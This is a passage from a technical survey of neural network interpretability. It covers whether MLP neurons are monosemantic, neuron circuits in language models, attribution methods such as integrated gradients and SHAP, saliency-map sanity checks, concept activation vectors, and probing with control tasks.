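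Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, work from the weights instead. A neuron in a recent language model usually has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector w. For a residual stream vector x, its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the neuron adds a times w to the stream. The activation can be positive or negative, because u · x can be either. Multiplying w by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For neurons already known to stand for one coherent concept, a few of these scores tend to be extreme and the rest unremarkable. The method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector with the same spiky pattern, hides the tokens it has found, and searches again, 50 times in all.

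When the researchers removed one such direction from a neuron's input weights, the neuron stopped responding to some texts but still responded to others. Descriptions that combined all the directions won two to three times as often as descriptions written from activating texts. So a neuron can have parts that researchers can switch off separately, and a single short label often omits some of those parts. The number of directions doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, though, because the method runs for a fixed number of rounds and may return several variations on the same subject.

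### The case for clean neurons

Cammarata, now a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the classic examples. In the car circuit, he says, no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car, and he knows of no other published circuit with that structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, which makes it another case like the twos-place unit.

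The retrained networks are better evidence than the reinterpreted examples. InceptionV1's last layer was notorious for having almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the late layers learn badly. After he added later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest networks covered coarser categories, with one car neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialized ones. If lack of room causes superposition, those neurons should instead have combined more unrelated things.

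That result goes against a clear prediction of the superposition hypothesis. But it comes from one family of image classifiers, and people had to judge what counts as easy to interpret. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Nobody has shown whether better training would change that result too.

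For the apparent mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects. In Cammarata's example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also fired on "diy", and from there spread to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, but each new thing it detected was related to what it detected before. Under superposition, by contrast, things share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other.

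Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. These estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, because the labelling tool had looked only at the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come.

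### Testing neurons in a large model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

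Tigges and colleagues then asked what the strong firings do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar firings into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that the important firings serve a few functions, which a short description can cover.

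AI agents wrote the descriptions, and three tests checked them. In the first, a judge model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy to pass. A description such as "fires on the percent sign in talk of the top 1%" can succeed just because most random text has no percent sign. In the second test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced it with simulated activations based on its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. This test is the most demanding of the three, since a vague description would produce activations of the wrong strength on the wrong tokens. In the third, agents used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion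 tokens.

### What a neuron writes

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at its inputs would classify it as polysemantic, because hacking and scripture look unrelated. In both cases, however, the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream, a name that the automated description of when it fires leaves out.

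Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this case to argue that researchers should look at what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, whatever activates it. They read these vectors as words using a method called the Jacobian lens, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The lens may miss concepts that have no word, so the true share could be higher.

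They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This addresses the concern that each layer might use its own code, which would make a neuron's output vector hard to interpret outside its own layer. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. The representation of a fact is therefore distributed, but its parts can be interpreted, as with the binary code for six.

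### Circuits made of neurons

Being able to interpret individual neurons is of little use if every answer depends on hundreds of thousands of them. Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for the simple task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", and after "The athletes that the managers like", it should be "do". The model gives both verbs a score, and m is the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's.

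To test a proposed circuit, the researchers leave its neurons alone and fix every other neuron at its average activation. With m(C) for the circuit, m(M) for the full model and m(∅) for the model with everything fixed at its average,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit scores it 3.8 points above, and the model with every neuron fixed at its average scores the two equally, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, tests whether the gap disappears when only the circuit's neurons are fixed at their averages.

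Earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders, but they represented neurons by the output of the MLP block, which is already in the coordinates of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues instead used activations from the middle of the block, which form a privileged basis, they found circuits 100 times smaller. They then switched to a better attribution method, RelP, which makes each neuron's attribution score less noisy by replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones that fit the current input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences, and neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, though the figure of 200 includes the same neuron more than once if it appears at several token positions.

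A circuit can be small without each of its neurons having a single meaning. The evidence on this comes from a second task, finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

### Objections to clean neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one reply, tests the sparsity figure on 23 open models. It counts the neurons that must stay on for each token when every model's loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts)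 models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

The reply also repeats the count on Goodfire's own model. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts, but did not prune a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse, though less so than 7.8%.

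The way the router sorts tokens may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly punctuation, its neurons will seem to specialize in punctuation. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the real router. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

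The descriptions may also depend on which texts were chosen. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether they would still be accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot. People who want to understand a model's internals mostly want to know what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary web text may not help with that.

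The role of weak activations is also unclear. Zeroing 92.2% of them reduces performance only slightly when averaged over ordinary text, but it could still do much more harm on a few rare inputs. Weak activations may also matter in combination, even where no single one does.

Other researchers are unconvinced by the whole argument. In the press report that *Media Monitor* summarizes, Chris Potts of Stanford says Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

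### Where the two sides conflict

Superposition in the residual stream is compatible with neurons that each stand for one thing, and may even result from them. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons that write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. If most of these neurons have their own meaning and write it in their own direction, the directions have to overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks near full capacity to have something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. The reasons given are that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that compression is needed far more in the stream than in the neurons. The toy models of 2022 fit this view well, since their hidden layer had no activation function.

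Overlap in the stream still makes it hard to understand the network from its weights. In the plane with five arrows, suppose one neuron writes feature 1 and a later neuron reads feature 2. Multiplying the two arrows gives a connection of 0.309, even if the features are unrelated and the later neuron's threshold removes the effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such useless or harmful connections interference weights, and argue that they would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together.

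The two sides disagree about whether later neurons in InceptionV1 recover the car signal from those dog neurons. One published example of a neuron that does so would be strong evidence against Cammarata. The older reading is currently based on a single circuit that one of its discoverers no longer believes in.

Researchers also disagree about the neurons of current language models, though less than it first appears. Turner and colleagues say that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context, and Avrahamy and colleagues say that most components are polysemantic. Cammarata says that about 90% of poles have one main job. Some of this disagreement comes from how they count meanings. The John neuron has two meanings if we go by its inputs and one if we go by its output, and the Colorado neuron has one or two depending on whether rare firings count. But the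 two sides also make different predictions about the remaining cases. If superposition explains them, the meanings that share a neuron should be mostly arbitrary, whereas if recursive generalization does, each extra meaning should have grown out of an earlier one. Researchers could test this by watching neurons during training, provided that the people who judge whether two meanings are related don't know which pairs share a neuron, since with enough ingenuity they could find a connection between almost any two things.

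Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since Hilton's figure is about the workings of whole models and Cammarata's is about single neurons. Correctly labelling each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token would still not explain how they combine to produce the next word. testingthewaters proposes checking whether any such explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

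## What can explanations in terms of the input tell us about the inside?

Much of explainable AI avoids interpreting hidden units by explaining decisions in terms of the input. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, point out that most explanations look like the training data: a heatmap for an image, highlighted words for a text, a set of rules for a table. A doctor can see that a bright patch on a heatmap lies over a lesion without knowing anything about hidden units.

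DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to make models easier to explain without losing accuracy, and to help users understand them and judge when to trust them.

### Gradients and baselines

The simplest attribution is a gradient. If S(x) is the output score we want to explain, the saliency of input i is

∂S/∂xᵢ

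Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and we take the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. A large slope means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Gradients can fail to show that an input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

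Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input and multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions of all the inputs always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

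Text needs an extra step because a token's number in the dictionary is an arbitrary label, so a slope with respect to it would mean nothing. Researchers instead score the entries of the token's embedding vector and add up the scores. The usual baseline is a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any token.

### Local models and Shapley values

LIME replaces the network with a simpler model that is accurate only near one input. It makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model g by minimizing

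Σ π(z) (S(z) − g(z))²

plus a penalty for complexity, where π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The slopes of g are the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. To apply them to a network, we add the inputs one at a time, note how much the score changes when each arrives, and average over every possible order. With d inputs, this gives

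φᵢ = Σ [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × (v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J))

The sum runs over all sets J of the other inputs, and v(J) is the score when only the inputs in J are present. A digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, sets of pixels. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so the popular SHAP software usually approximates them.

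A network can't run with inputs missing, so attribution methods that remove an input need a way to fill it in. Suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both inputs average 0, and in the case being explained both equal 4. Filling in the absent input with random values from the data gives attributions of 4 and 0, which reflect what the network uses, but this tests the network on pairs that never occur. Predicting the absent input from the present one gives attributions of 2 and 2, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so half the credit goes to an input the network never uses.

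### One product, several answers

Even a function as simple as f = x₁ × x₂ has several different explanations. At (2, 3), its output is 6 and its gradient is (3, 2), because the slope for each input is the value of the other.

| Method | Reference point | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 3 | 2 |
| LIME, with many symmetric samples | none | about 3 | about 2 |
| Gradient × input | none | 6 | 6 |
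| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

For integrated gradients with the baseline (1, 1), the slope for x₁ rises from 1 to 3 along the line and averages 2. Since x₁ moves by 1, its attribution is 2. The slope for x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ moves by 2, so its attribution is 3. The two attributions add up to 5, the difference between the output of 6 and the baseline's output of 1.

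The gradient ranks x₁ higher, integrated gradients with baseline (1, 1) rank x₂ higher, and with baseline (0, 0) they rank the two equally. None of these rankings is a mistake. The gradient measures how a small change to the current input would affect the output, while integrated gradients divide the change in output from the baseline to the current input between x₁ and x₂.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but not always. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first number, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and recommend that researchers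 publish the baseline and similar choices with every heatmap.

### Different hidden layers, same explanation

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP are all implementation invariant, which means that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a requirement, arguing that the credit given to the inputs shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happens to find.

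However, implementation invariance severely limits what a method can tell us about hidden layers. Networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly unrelated hidden activations, as the XOR experiments with added idle units showed. An implementation-invariant method gives identical explanations for all of them, so it can't reveal how their representations differ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does use the hidden layers. It treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and passes it backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

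Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j in the next layer. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f and g have the same output everywhere, since both give 0 whenever x₁ is below 1. At (3, 1) both give 1, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) assign 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both. In f, the hidden activations are 3 and 1, so they contribute 3 and −1. LRP divides each contribution by their sum without the bias, which is 2, and gives 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and LRP gives 2 and −1.

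So LRP's scores do depend on a difference inside the network, but they don't show that the difference is whether the network subtracts 1 before or after the hidden layer. LRP also gives every hidden unit a relevance score, which measures how much the unit contributed without identifying what it represents.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether saliency maps change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing general about which images go with which labels.

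Randomizing layers substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which combines the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by its gradient. Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

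With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so with a black baseline the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Gradient × input has the same problem, and so does one common form of LRP, which is identical to gradient × input for ReLU networks without biases.

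Defenders of these methods replied that the tests could mislead. In a note about an earlier workshop version of the work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the apparent failure of integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices: the workshop version ignored the signs of the attributions and counted black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get an attribution of 0 from any network, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left those pixels out, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the image by random numbers gives. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0.

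The choice of task matters too. In a digit image, the digit is the only object, so even a random network's map may reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks with a known right answer. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was untrained.

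*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised two further objections to the test. Pure noise scores very well, because a noisy map never resembles its earlier version. And if a patch of lake has no effect on what the lower layers pass on, randomizing the weights above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When the researchers covered up parts of images to see which ones affected the output, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP predicted the effects better than gradients did.

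These replies show that the test can't rank methods, but they don't show that Guided Backprop is reliable. In the network f above, raising x₂ lowers the output whenever the output is positive. Yet Guided Backprop gives x₂ a score of 0 for every input, because the signal passed back to x₂ is negative and the method discards negative signals.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, and its results remain hard to interpret. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, SmoothGrad maps (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the originals after the last layers were randomized. The correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomized too. *FedXCrop* concludes that the maps mostly reflect low-level image structure, but Binder and colleagues' argument about intact lower layers could explain part of the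 result. Results also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a similarity of 0.963 to its original by one measure after full randomization, but the most important regions of the two maps overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

We also learn little about hidden representations when a method passes the test. Randomizing the weights changes the function the network computes, so an implementation-invariant method can pass by responding only to that function.

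### What can we predict from a score?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when a method satisfies completeness and a condition called linearity, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the input would increase the output, nor does a score of zero imply that the input doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. Linearity requires that when a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

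A function f of one input shows why we can't infer a function's behavior near an input from an attribution score that satisfies completeness. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness requires the score to equal f(2) − f(0). If f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 6, the score is 6, even if f peaks at 1.5 and is falling at 2. We could also give the score any value by changing f near 0 while leaving it unchanged around 2. Neural networks are flexible enough to contain such curves for every input.

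The theorem considers someone who sees only the attribution and must guess which of two behaviours the network shows near the input, such as rising or falling. The success rate for each behaviour is how often they identify it correctly, in the worst case over all the networks that show it. The two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

The theorem is about the worst case, so ordinary trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method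 did much better than chance. However, these tests scored single pixels, and people usually read heatmaps by region.

One alternative is to run the network many times on altered inputs. If ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the network's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, attribute uninformative explanations to the complexity of the function rather than to the explanation methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the network's possible predictions on other inputs. A gradient is uninformative for an arbitrary smooth function, which could turn sharply just beyond the point we measured. But if we know that the curvature never exceeds 1, and the output is 2 and the slope is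 3, then the output one unit further on must lie between 4.5 and 5.5. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Their results cover tabular data and fit the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, who suspected that gradients did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it were simpler.

When inputs are correlated, a correct explanation of one network may not apply to a network from another training run. If two inputs carry almost the same information, one run may produce a network that relies on the first input and another run a network that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no ranking of inputs taken from a single model can be at once faithful to that model, stable across equally good models, and complete.

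### What attribution is good for

Attribution is useful for finding network behavior to check. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. We can see that this is wrong without knowing how the hidden layers represent names, and we can confirm the name's effect by changing it and running the network again.

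They also found a design flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This made the researchers suspect a problem, but they had to examine the network's architecture to learn that it didn't properly combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

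The same methods can explain a hidden activation instead of the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) computed the gradient of a middle layer's activations in a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time). The resulting map showed that the layer was most sensitive to certain moments in the middle and high frequencies.

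A saliency map for a layer or unit shows where in the input it is sensitive, but several properties can occupy the same place. For the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, a good map would highlight the cat's face in one photograph and the front of the car in another. We would expect these same highlights whether the neuron detected two unrelated objects or the V shape they share.

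## How can a hidden layer be matched to human concepts?

Other methods start from concepts people already have, such as stripes, airplanes or nouns, and look for something in the layer that matches them, instead of mapping where in the input a unit is sensitive.

### Matching single units

Feature visualisation brings in the human concept last. It starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels until one chosen unit responds as strongly as possible:

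x* = argmax [aᵢ(x) − λR(x)]

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation, R penalizes unnatural images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the first hidden layer of the digit network, we can solve this by hand. If we maximize the unit's total before squashing, ignore the limits on pixel values, and let R be the sum of the squared pixels, the solution is x* = w/2λ. This is the unit's weights drawn as a picture, which looked almost random in 3Blue1Brown's network. Deeper units have no such formula, so the method can reveal more there. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) mentions a car detector that a network built from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

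The penalty makes the picture partly reflect the researcher's idea of a natural image, but without it the search often ends in images that activate the unit and are unrecognisable to a person. Someone also has to interpret the picture, and Räz notes that some visualisations mix several subjects and others have no discernible meaning.

Network Dissection replaces that judgement with a score. It applies to convolutional networks, in which a unit uses the same weights at every position and so produces a map of activations. The method keeps the region M where the unit is most active and compares it with the region L that carries a given label, such as "airplane":

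IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If M covers 300 pixels, L covers 400 and they share 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. The researchers add up the overlaps and unions over many images and give the unit the label with the best score. This way, they found an airplane detector in a network trained only to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars.

The score only shows which label on the list fits best. The twos-place unit of the binary digit code, for example, would get the name of whichever listed shape overlapped most with its activations. Räz adds that a longer list wouldn't show which concept a unit detects, because the same region can be described in many ways. Where we see an airplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions get the same score.

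### Matching directions

A concept may correspond to a direction in the layer's activation space instead of a single unit. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find such directions from examples. To test for stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, record the layer's activations for both, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. They then measure how a small step in that direction would change the network's score for a class such as zebra:

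S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activation vector and h computes the zebra score from it. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (short for testing with concept activation vectors) is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets a perfect 1.

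Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) attributes the variation between vectors to the choice of random pictures and to randomness in training the classifier.

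A stable vector can still represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, because the examples used to build the vector had defined the concept partly by what CEOs wear.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how much the choice of pictures can matter. They trained a skin-cancer classifier and checked whether it relied on a microscope-lens artefact that appeared in none of its training images. They ran the check on nine sets of pictures, across which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance. Only the pictures can explain this increase, because the classifier stayed the same. Concept vectors also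 gave the artefact high scores, which rose and fell across the sets.

ICON, their alternative, estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. By ICON's estimate, the artefact explained less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers. But variance doesn't show whether a network uses a concept either, since the idle hidden units that Theiss and colleagues added to their XOR networks could account for most of a layer's variance without affecting the output.

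### Probes and their controls

A probe doesn't involve the network's output at all. Researchers train it on activation vectors h from labelled inputs, and in the simplest case it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Success on new inputs shows that the layer contains information about the property, but a powerful probe might do much of the work itself.

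Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

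| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorizing meaningless ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

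This explanation also points to a weakness of the control task. The random tag depends on the word, and the hidden state contains information about the word, so success on random tags doesn't come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that got 74% on random tags. The method had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested that it learned the least of the task itself.

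Researchers now design the control to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it solve a task when inserted into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position made the probes perform worse in all 50 cases, so they had detected more than position.

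The property may also be obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score a classifier gets from simple features of the input without using the model:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and U is the share of the gap that the probe recovers. Garg re-examined a well-known claim that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. Fragments of the place names alone explained 61% of the variance in world coordinates, but the published probes still recovered 63 to 77% of the remaining gap for world and US places. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than the names, many of which contain boroughs or street numbers. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94 to 98%, but a classifier that read only the conversation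 scored 92 to 98%. The role-played users were written to reveal these facts, so the test can't show whether the model represents them.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

Even a selective probe shows only what a layer contains. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested what the language model BERT uses by removing information and checking whether it got worse at predicting words. If w is the direction a linear probe relies on, we can remove it with

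h′ = h − (w · h)w / ‖w‖²

which leaves h′ with no component along w. They then trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the commonest label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. The table gives its accuracy after each removal. The last two columns come from *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), which removed just one direction per label, found from that label's average activation.

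| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Repeated removal | Random control | One direction per label | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
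| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | – | – |

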